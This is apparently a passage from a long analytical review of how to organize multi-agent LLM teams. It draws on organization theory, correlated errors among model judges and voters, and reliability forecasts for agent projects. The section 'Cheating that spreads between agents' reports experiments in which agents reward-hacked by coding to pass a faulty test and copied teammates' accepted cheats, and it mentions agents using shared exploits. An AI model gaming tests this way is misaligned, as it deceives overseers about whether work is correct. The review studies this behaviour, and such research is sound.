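- **Shared training.** Copies share more of their errors than colleagues with different backgrounds do.
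- **Careers.** Agents don't hope for promotion or fear dismissal, which removes the usual human motives for hiding bad news. They may still hide it, as the login example shows, but theories about incentives at work don't explain why.
- **Authority.** A person who receives an order may be persuaded by it, resent it or quietly ignore it. A model trained to satisfy users may simply rewrite its text to please whoever gave the order.

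Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that designers should adapt organization science to how models behave instead of copying it. For example, they point out that standard theories of organization design don't allow for agents that drift from their assigned roles during a long conversation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise says that agent teams often fail in similar ways to human teams, but that these failures may be more common because models and people think differently.

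These positions are closer than they appear, because the INSEAD paper claims only that the problems are universal and leaves open which solutions suit AI agents. That claim seems right, but it is modest. An engineer who accepts it knows that a team must somehow share information, but not whether a manager, a shared file or direct messages would work best, or how often each would fail.

Agent teams can already be organized differently from most firms. In *Agensh* (2026), a system designed for up to 1,024 agents, nobody assigns the work. Each agent proposes a subtask, claims it in a shared record, does the work, checks it against acceptance criteria and merges it. Agents settle overlapping claims by direct message, an example of Thompson's mutual adjustment. They still have to divide and allocate tasks, but they do so as they work.

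### Sorting failures and predicting them

A near-perfect fit between MAST and a list of universal problems is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any failure could be sorted after the fact under four headings as broad as division, allocation, information and rewards. The sorting would be more informative if some plausible failures fit none of the headings, or if researchers had used the headings to predict a new team's failures before running it.

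Counting the failures under a heading can also mislead, because successful runs contain the same faults. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to failed and successful runs. With Gemini-3-Flash, 71% of failed runs contained repeated steps, but so did 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checks distinguished failed runs from successful ones much better, since they appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. If half of all runs fail, a run with repeated steps fails 55% of the time, and one with an incorrect check fails more than 80% of the time.

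Even that second figure is partly circular, because an observer who knows that a team approved a wrong answer will naturally label the check incorrect. To use that label in a forecast, someone would have to assign it before learning how the run ended.

Larger catalogues don't solve this problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built a taxonomy of 26 detailed labels from 3,211 failed runs. A random sample of 50 runs recovered all the broad categories and 81% of the detailed labels, while 500 runs recovered 95%. This helps in deciding how many records to read, but it shows only that the same kinds of failure recur within the same collection of runs. The labels are also less stable than the counts suggest, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different judge models disagreed about the finer categories when given the same outputs and definitions.

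An agent team's failure modes depend on its architecture. In MAST's frameworks, agents generally share an orchestrator and a workspace, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private state. It reports that three of MAST's failure modes, including repeated steps, don't arise in these teams, but new ones do, such as a useful capability that no other agent discovers. In organizational terms, that is an allocation problem, so the broad category still applies. But forecasters also need failure rates, and MAST's 15.7% figure for repeated steps doesn't carry over to these teams.

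*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that one could predict a team's typical failures from its configuration alone. It offers three cases in which agents estimated probabilities for prediction markets. When agents criticised one another, they abandoned a correct minority view. In a sequential pipeline, later agents became confident without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Agents that had to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint, a failure that doesn't match any single MAST mode well. The first two failures are what one would expect from those arrangements, but three cases can only illustrate the idea. To test it, researchers would have to specify the expected failure for each arrangement and then count how often it occurs over many new runs.

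### When later information can overturn earlier work

In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Ju (2026) derives predictions from the task instead of from past failures. Ju uses the CALM theorem (Consistency As Logical Monotonicity), a result from distributed computing that engineers use to decide when computers that hold parts of a database can work without waiting for each other.

A task is monotonic if new information can add to or refine earlier conclusions but never overturn them. To state this exactly, let a history be the events so far, and let Obs(H) be the set of results that are acceptable after history H. The task is monotonic if, whenever H₂ extends H₁,

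every o in Obs(H₁) has some o′ in Obs(H₂) that equals or refines it.

If one agent reports that at least five countries subsidise heat pumps and another finds a sixth, the team can update the count to "at least six" without contradicting the first report. But if two agents share a budget of 100, one agent's request for 60 is fine only until the other asks for 50. Then one of them has to accept less.

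By the CALM theorem, agents can guarantee a correct result without coordination if and only if the task is monotonic. Coordination here means only making an agent wait or forcing events into an order. Agents may still send each other messages, so a task that needs no coordination in this sense can still have coordination overhead, measured in tokens.

Ju then applies the criterion to Thompson's three kinds of interdependence.

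| Work | Can later information overturn a result? | What correctness requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | No | Nothing beyond combining the results |
| Sequential, with results that only add | No | Each step receives its inputs in order |
| Reciprocal, with feedback that only adds | No | Messages arrive, but nobody has to wait for agreement |
| Any work with feedback that revises or limits earlier results | Yes | Full coordination |

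The third row refines Thompson's account, which assigned mutual adjustment, the most demanding method, to all reciprocal work. Suppose two subagents are researching the Danish and Swedish subsidies, and each keeps finding the names of cross-border schemes that the other should look up. Their work is reciprocal, but each message only adds to the other's list, so they can keep working independently. The grant levels and the budget belong in the last row because a smaller budget can make an earlier grant level unaffordable.

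The criterion also shows a need for coordination that Thompson's labels miss. Converting each country's subsidy into euros is monotonic, since adding a country never changes an earlier row. Ranking the countries is not monotonic, because a subagent that declares Norway the most generous after reading nine studies may have to withdraw that claim after reading the tenth. The subagent therefore has to know that it has all ten studies before it starts ranking, even though this step looks like an ordinary handoff in a chain.

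Some of the theorem is true almost by definition, because Ju defines pooled work as work whose parts are monotonic and whose results always combine without conflict, then proves that the whole is monotonic. Real country studies may not meet that definition, for instance if two subagents use incompatible meanings of "subsidy". The theorem is useful because it gives an orchestrator a question to ask about each division of the work: could one agent's result force another to withdraw something?

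The theorem also assumes reliable messages and deterministic evaluation of the task. But agents make mistakes, and correcting one overturns an earlier result. If a checker finds that the Danish grant is wrong after the ranking subagent has used it, the ranking has to change too. The checks that stop errors from compounding are therefore feedback that needs coordination, even in a workflow that would be monotonic if no agent made errors. Ju's savings apply to work that doesn't need such repairs.

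### An estimate of avoidable coordination

Suppose a team has ten equal tasks, three of which need coordination, and coordinating a task triples its cost. Coordinating all ten costs 30 units. Coordinating only the three costs 16, so 14 of the 30 units, or 47%, were avoidable. In general, if a fraction f of tasks needs coordination and coordination multiplies a task's cost by c, the avoidable share is

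(1 − f)(c − 1) / c

To estimate f, Ju classified 65 business workflows from the American Productivity & Quality Center, each suited to a team of two to five. Forty-eight (74%) were monotonic, including nine whose steps had to be done in order. The other 17 all involved dividing a limited resource, such as money, staff, stock or production capacity. A language model then classified 13,417 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and labeled 42% of them monotonic. With values of c between 2.3 and 4.4, the avoidable share is between 24% and 57%.

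Ju says this is an upper bound because it compares selective coordination with an organization that coordinates every task equally, and an organization that follows Thompson's advice already does better than that. The values of c come from token counts in ten simulated tasks for AI agents, so they are weak evidence about spending in human firms.

The classifications are uncertain too. Ju labelled the 65 workflows and calibrated the language model against those labels, so their close agreement doesn't show that Ju's labels are correct. When Ju reconsidered ten workflows under other reasonable assumptions, three changed category. One screening question is whether a task's correctness depends on the specific content of another agent's output, and a "yes" counts as a need for full coordination. Taken literally, this would include nearly every handoff in a chain, even though a chain needs only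 the right order according to the theorem.

Ju tested the boundary with teams of GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the coordinated version, an orchestrator assigned the parts, passed results between agents and resolved conflicts. In the uncoordinated version, each agent saw only its own subtask, and a program joined the outputs. Every team ran each of ten tasks ten times in both versions.

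Without coordination, the teams produced valid results at least 90% of the time on the four pooled tasks, such as writing marketing content. On four tasks that divided budgets, staff or capacity, no model produced a valid result without coordination. Coordination recovered much of that loss. All three models passed one of the two sequential tasks every time, but on the other, escalating support tickets, the two Claude models passed only 60% and 70% of the time.

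The row of zeros is limited evidence. Several agents that divide a budget without seeing each other's requests will nearly always exceed it, so the set-up almost guarantees failure. The ten repetitions also used a temperature of 0, which removes most of a model's randomness, so they were nearly identical.

An orchestrator could avoid the conflict by giving each agent a fixed share of the budget in advance. Ju notes that dividing a resource beforehand can move a task across the boundary. In the heat pump report, the orchestrator could set the total budget and the number of homes before the subagents start drafting. Their drafts would then fit together, but the orchestrator would have made the most important decision before either subagent had looked at the evidence.

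### A manager who can send work back

Thompson's concept of mutual adjustment does not specify who makes the final decision. In Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam's model of human teams, equals tend to converge on vague, averaged positions, while a leader with stable beliefs moves the team towards a clear position, though the team may settle too early on a bad one. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested whether a manager's authority has the same effect on AI agents.

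Their teams wrote business reports about 43 gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews from Amazon. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. A hierarchical team and a flat team each wrote one report on every laptop. The manager could send work back for revision up to twice in the hierarchical team, but could only comment in the flat one. The experimenters randomly assigned five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to the roles, and used the same assignment for both reports on a laptop.

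A panel of the same five models then scored each report from 1 to 5. The flat teams scored 4.72 for usefulness and the hierarchical teams 4.62, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations (p = 0.009). Flat teams also wrote slightly more clearly (0.34 standard deviations, p = 0.030), though this result fell just short of statistical significance in a second test. Overall, the flat team's report won for 28 laptops, lost for 14 and tied for one. Both kinds of team got nearly all the facts about the laptops right. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens.

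The loss seems to come from the revisions. Before any revision, the hierarchical teams' drafts were indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports on every measure of the text. The final versions were not longer, but they contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could", and each revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. Agachan and colleagues suspect that the writers complied with the manager without changing their assessment. The manager had no power to punish, so any such compliance came from the writers' training. But nobody measured what the models believed, and a writer shown its old draft beside a list of complaints might produce muddled text for other reasons.

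The two arrangements differed in more than authority. The hierarchical manager read everything the team had written, while the flat one read only the latest output, and the hierarchical team could take 15 steps instead of nine. The flat team's writer also never revised its report. So the experiment mainly compares a first draft with one that a manager may have sent back for revision. That comparison is still useful because many frameworks include such a manager by default.

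I put less weight on the quality scores than on the extra tokens. A tenth of a point on a five-point scale is a small difference, and the judges may prefer confident prose. Some laptops had only five reviews, so a report full of "may" and "could" might reflect the evidence better.

Other results favour hierarchy. *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared a flat team with one organized like a company, in which executives plan, workers draft and review, and a last layer controls the final answer. The tasks were questions with short, checkable answers. The hierarchy scored higher in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens in all nine. With GPT-5 mini on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the flat team scored 50 and the hierarchy 69.

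This comparison changes much more than the manager's authority. Every member of the flat team joined one shared discussion, while the hierarchy could use fewer agents on an easy question, which alone would save tokens. On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, where people score about 89, a single GPT-5 mini scored only 31 and the hierarchy 63. Such low scores for a capable model suggest that much of the gain came from putting answers in the right form or recognising questions that have no answer.

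Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when a manager can verify the work and hurts when it can only give opinions. Their experiment supports only the second claim, because the teams' accuracy on checkable facts was nearly perfect with or without a manager. *OrgAgent* and the ChatDev repair are consistent with the first claim, since short answers and programs are easier to check than advice about selling laptops. An experimenter could test the first claim directly by keeping Agachan and colleagues' teams and varying only whether the manager has a reliable test of the work.

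People may also respond to an AI manager better than models do. In an earlier preregistered experiment by Zohrehvand and others, an AI manager that could only communicate with its human workers improved the team's performance.

### Managers for pooled and sequential work

In *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026) used Thompson's categories to design teams. Their system, ORCH, controls firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters in a simulated wildfire. The units have different abilities. For example, drones scout quickly but can't put out fires, and bulldozers clear vegetation but can't rescue anyone.

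ORCH has two types of manager. A horizontal manager handles pooled work by giving its members separate tasks, such as different areas to search, and adjusting the assignments as reports come in. A vertical manager handles sequential work. It divides a mission into phases and starts each one only when the previous phase has met its conditions, so the drones find the fire before the helicopters carry firefighters to it. Managers can supervise other managers, so a vertical manager can run a mission in which the work within each phase is pooled.

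Ji and colleagues tested ORCH on 25 missions with three to 50 units, using eight language models, and compared it with four earlier systems. When people designed the hierarchy for each mission, ORCH's final score was 64% higher than the earlier systems' on average, and its efficiency was 74% higher. When one language model designed the hierarchy and a second criticised the design, the gains were 44% and 53%. Larger models didn't always do better than smaller ones.

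These gains are large and cover many missions, but the four other systems also differ from ORCH in their prompts and planning methods, so the averages don't show how much of the gain comes from matching managers to the type of work. A more direct test would deliberately give ORCH the wrong managers, such as a vertical manager for drones that could all search at once. Thompson's theory predicts that this team would lose time waiting. A horizontal manager in charge of a rescue should do worse still, since it might send firefighters out before anyone knew where the fire was.

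ORCH has no third type of manager for reciprocal work, although the missions include some. In several of them, a helicopter breaks down, a second fire starts or unexpected civilians appear, and assignments that made sense a minute earlier no longer do. By Ju's criterion, these missions need coordination. Units in ORCH report such changes to their manager, which revises the plan, instead of adjusting directly to one another. The plan can change within minutes, but the hierarchy stays fixed until the mission ends, even if it no longer suits the work.

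## Checkers and voters that share the same errors

A manager that revises a plan can get the revision wrong, and a checker can approve a bad country study. Organizations guard against such mistakes by having several people do or review the same work. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended this overlap, which administrative reformers often regarded as waste. He described an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. He attributed airliners' reliability to this redundancy and argued that public agencies could benefit from it too.

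A backup part works like a second attempt at the same job. If the part and its backup each fail once in 100 flights, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight only once in 10,000.

### Two approvals or either of two

The effect of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if both reviewers accept it, with a polyarchy, in which one acceptance is enough. If each reviewer independently accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p).

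Suppose reviewers of the heat pump report each approve 90% of sound country studies and 10% of unsound ones, and judge independently.

| Rule | Sound studies approved | Unsound studies approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 1% |
| Either of two can approve | 99% | 19% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |

Requiring both reviewers to approve a study lets through fewer bad studies but rejects more good ones, and accepting a study when either reviewer approves does the reverse. The majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but takes more reviewing. Sah and Stiglitz later extended their analysis to committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988).

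The better rule depends on what each mistake costs. In a 1985 version of the article, Sah and Stiglitz let a share α of projects be good, each with a gain of z₁, while each bad project brings a loss of z₂. If a reviewer accepts good projects with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂, the polyarchy is more profitable when

α z₁ p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) z₂ p₂(1 − p₂)

With the reviewers in the table, p(1 − p) is 0.09 on both sides and cancels out. If 95% of an agent's steps are sound, requiring two approvals is therefore better only when accepting a bad step does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Rejecting a good step wastes roughly one step of work. An unnoticed error in a chain spoils its own step and all the later ones, so the two-approval rule is better until about 19 steps remain. In pooled work, where a bad part spoils only itself, the either-of-two rule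 is usually better.

### What common errors do to a vote

The table assumes that reviewers err independently. Three voters who are each wrong 10% of the time would then produce a wrong majority 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

Now suppose that 30% of each voter's errors are common to all three, perhaps because they all misunderstand the same term in Danish law. On 3% of questions, all three are wrong. On the other 97%, each voter errs independently with probability 0.07/0.97, or about 7.2%, so the majority is wrong about 1.5% of the time. The majority's overall error rate is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.015, or about 4.4%.

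| Voters | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority if 30% of errors are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.0% |

Adding voters removes only the independent errors, so the error rate can't fall below 3%. With nine voters, a forecast that assumes independence understates the error rate by a factor of more than 30. MAKER's voting rule avoided this problem because the model's errors on Hanoi moves were nearly random.

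### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, the pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

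Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models. The agreement still makes voting less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

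Other studies measure the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. If n voters have an average correlation of ρ, their average vote is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. However many voters there are, this number stays below 1/ρ. It measures how much information the votes contain, and doesn't directly predict how often the majority will be right.

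Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Together, the nine models were worth about two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent voters. Panels of ten people were worth four to six independent voters, though Kohli estimated this by simulating the panels from pooled human answers.

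*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. The table compares its results with Kohli's and with those of *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product labels.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent voters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
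| Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Three frontier models from three developers | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 | *SynthAVE* |

A panel can still be useful when the number is low. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* together beat every individual judge, but Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. Nobody knows in advance, though, which member will be best.

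Correlations between strong models can also be low. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks. But the paper compares how far their answers deviated from a standard, which is different from counting the wrong answers they shared.

### More capable models

Most of the evidence suggests that more capable models make more similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same with a measure that also uses the probabilities models assign to each answer. In Hossain and colleagues' comparison, the three frontier judges were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five open models, given the same kind of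 prompt, were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

Part of that difference could come from mistakes in the answer key. If a reference answer is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. These apparent errors are a small share of the total for a judge that is wrong a third of the time, but could be a large share for one that is wrong 8% of the time. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the reference answers and found little effect, but they ran that test on the weaker judges.

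A higher correlation also doesn't mean that capable models fail together more often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With the averages above, two of the open judges are both wrong about 16% of the time, and two of the frontier judges about 5%. The frontier pair is safer in absolute terms, but its second judge adds less. It catches only about 40% of the first judge's errors, compared with 92% if the errors were independent.

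In the earlier example of ten steps that are each 95% reliable, a checker that catches 40% of errors raises the job's reliability from 60% to 73%, while one that catches 92% raises it to 94%. The correlation between the frontier judges' errors also makes the two-approval rule less effective. If two reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of unsound studies, with that correlation they both approve 6% of them, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

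Using models from different developers is only a limited remedy for shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, using classifiers that labeled claims as true or false based on the models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker may help more than an unrelated one.

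Voting can't produce the right answer when every voter is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, three voters who are each wrong half the time can look independent in every pair and still all fail together either a quarter of the time or never. Seventeen problems is also a small sample, and some may have faulty reference answers.

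A designer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The test misses wrong answers that don't contradict each other, and a team that has misread the law would probably give answers of that kind.

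### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes "monoculture collapse", in which similar models fail on the same input, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors. The correlations above concern models that never saw each other's answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that do see each other's work.

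Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail that test. Vaid told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating meant writing such code to pass the faulty test.

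When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a cheating program that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed what the record said about it. When a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, catching the cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway.

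Agents can learn from an acceptance label that the system tolerates the cheat, and from the program how to do it. The experiments suggest that both matter. Telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, although they had no example to copy. But agents also copied rejected cheats, which gave them an example but no sign that cheating was tolerated.

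Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On one problem, where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On the other problem, which a third of the agents worked on, only the planted agents cheated. Cheating can evidently spread through a large network, but one problem is too few to estimate how fast it usually spreads.

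The results also depend heavily on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Claude isn't always the safer choice.

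Similar behaviour has spread outside planned experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so we can't tell from the incident how much they influenced one another. Vaid's experiments can measure that influence because they varied what otherwise identical agents saw.

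These results don't show how ordinary mistakes spread. In Vaid's task, agents had a reason to copy a cheat, because cheating was the only way to pass the faulty test. An agent gains nothing by copying an old exchange rate, but it may do so without noticing that the rate is wrong. Nam and colleagues put wrong answers into conversations and found that honest errors can still influence later work. A model's accuracy without the wrong answer did not reliably predict its accuracy with it. Vaid's 94% is not an estimate of the chance that a second subagent repeats the first one's honest mistake. To measure that, an experimenter could put an honest error in the shared record and vary its label in the same way.

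The remedies differ too. Keeping agents from seeing each other's work prevents copying, but agents that all misread the same instruction will still make the same error.

### Perrow and the high-reliability reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason to doubt added safeguards in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He wrote about systems that are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes others and there is little slack to stop them, and whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee. Each safeguard adds parts and connections to such a system, which makes it harder to understand and creates new ways for it to fail. In 1966, for example, a metal plate added for safety to the Fermi reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

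Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin reached a more hopeful view by studying organizations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These high-reliability organizations use a lot of redundancy. Several people watch the same operation from different positions, staff report their own errors, and even a junior sailor can halt flight operations on a carrier's deck. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents behind a safety record that looked excellent, some of them caused by safety measures, and sided mostly with Perrow.

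Vaid's agents were tightly coupled, since each agent saw the others' programs in the next round. The safeguards caused the kind of trouble Perrow described. The automatic check approved cheats, and the record kept showing cheats that the AI reviewer had rejected. The experiments didn't test the other half of Perrow's claim, that such safeguards make a team harder for people to understand.

Some high-reliability practices also worked. When one teammate had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent had posted a warning, and to two when two honest agents had. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Unlike the sailor, the honest agents had no power to stop anything. In the 260-configuration comparison, central checking also reduced some errors in agent teams.

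So far the evidence favours Perrow when the safeguard is another language model that shares the team's training and writes to the team's record. It favours the high-reliability view when a check uses independent information, as GCC did in the compiler project, or can act before the system accepts the work. Vaid recommends accepting a program only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

Perrow thought some technologies are tightly coupled by nature, but designers can easily loosen the coupling in most agent teams. When an agent had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A handoff that loses useful findings can also keep the next agent from picking up bad habits.

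## A worked forecast for a month-long project

Suppose the housing ministry now needs a website where households can apply for the heat pump subsidy. A skilled developer would take 160 hours, or about a month, to write it. The results so far allow a rough forecast of whether agents could do the job instead.

### One agent working alone

Assume that the agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that the website is typical of the software tasks METR uses to measure horizons, and that the finished site either works or doesn't. The 40-hour figure is illustrative, but according to Faisal, METR's latest measurements for recent models are close to it, at about a work week.

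The project takes 160 hours, four times the agent's 50% time horizon of 40 hours. Under a constant hazard, the agent succeeds with probability 0.5^4, or about 6%. Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the probability is 0.5^(4^0.6), or about 20%. METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 30%. The three forecasts are the same at 40 hours, but at 160 hours the highest is almost five times the lowest.

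The horizon is uncertain too. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the mix of tasks in the older suite often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the agent's true horizon is between 20 and 80 hours, its chance of finishing the website is between 0.4% and 25% under a constant hazard, and between 9% and 35% under the Weibull curve.

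### Eight fresh agents

Now assume the website divides into eight parts that take 20 hours each, such as the application form, the eligibility rules and the payment system. A different agent writes each part, all eight have to work, the agents fail independently, and nothing goes missing in the handoffs.

Under a constant hazard, the split doesn't change the chance of success. Each agent succeeds 71% of the time, and 0.71^8 is again about 6%. Under the Weibull curve, each agent succeeds 63% of the time, so the chance that all eight do is about 3%. Splitting a task into n equal parts multiplies the exponent of the Weibull formula by n^(1−k), which is 2.3 here. When k is below 1, the hazard is highest at the start of a task, and eight fresh agents have to get through that risky start eight times instead of once.

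This looks like a good reason never to replace an agent halfway through a job. But it follows only if the curve describes how risk changes within a task, which researchers dispute. Suppose instead that every project has its own constant hazard, and that these hazards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2.5% per hour. The average success rate on tasks of t hours is then

1 / (1 + t/40)

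which is 50% at 40 hours and 20% at 160, the same as the Weibull forecasts. If all eight parts of the website share the project's hazard, a fresh agent faces the same risk as the one it replaces, and the chance of success stays at 20% after the split.

Fresh agents could even help. If the hazard rises within a task, as Zhao's estimates suggest for some strong models, each new agent starts with a low hazard. With a k of 1.5, splitting the website would raise the chance of success from 0.4% to 14%.

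METR's definition of a task further complicates the comparison because it excludes work that is trivial to split. If the eight parts are unrelated, they are eight separate 20-hour tasks, and the Weibull forecast is 3% even if one agent writes them all. The 20% forecast applies to a project whose parts are related, which is harder to divide.

### Checks and retries

Next, assume that a perfect check follows each part, never rejecting sound work, and that a new agent redoes any part that fails. Also assume that each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. In the last column of the table, this chance depends on the particular project's hazard.

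| Arrangement | Constant hazard | Weibull, restarting with each agent | Mix of easy and hard projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole website | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Eight parts, no checks | 6% | 3% | 20% |
| Eight checked parts, one retry each | 49% | 31% | 49% |
| Eight checked parts, two retries each | 82% | 67% | 66% |

Without checks, the forecast for eight agents differs by a factor of almost eight between the last two columns. With two retries per part, the two forecasts are nearly the same, so the dispute over hazard rates matters much less to a manager with good checks.

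The retries don't add much work, because most parts need none. On average, agents attempt at most 221 hours' worth of work under a constant hazard and 240 under the Weibull curve. Three attempts at the whole website could take 480 hours' worth, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% under a constant hazard and 49% under the Weibull curve. With only one retry per part, though, splitting the website into parts has a slightly lower chance of success under the Weibull curve than two attempts at the whole website (31% against 37%).

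Real checks miss errors. The next table keeps the two retries but lets some faulty parts through.

| Share of faulty parts that the checks catch | Constant hazard | Weibull, restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 67% |
| 90% | 62% | 47% |
| 40% | 17% | 9% |
| None | 6% | 3% |

The 40% is roughly the share of one frontier judge's errors that another caught in Hossain and colleagues' comparison. More retries can't make up for a weak check, because a faulty part that passes is never retried. If the checks catch 90% of faulty parts, even unlimited retries give no more than 72% under a constant hazard and 64% under the Weibull curve.

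Missed errors also limit the benefit of smaller parts. With perfect checks and two retries, a project split into sixteen ten-hour parts would succeed 94% of the time under the constant-hazard forecast and 75% under the Weibull forecast. If the checks catch only 90% of faulty parts, using these smaller parts still raises the constant-hazard forecast from 62% to 71%, but the Weibull forecast stays at 47% because the extra restarts cancel the gain from shorter parts. Very small parts may not help under any curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for agents, so cutting a half-hour part into fifteen pieces would mostly add chances to fail.

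### Parts that always fail

The assumption about retries is probably too generous. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks near its horizon on every run and had mixed results on another third. If half the runs on the mixed tasks fail, about two-thirds of all failures are on tasks the model can't do at all.

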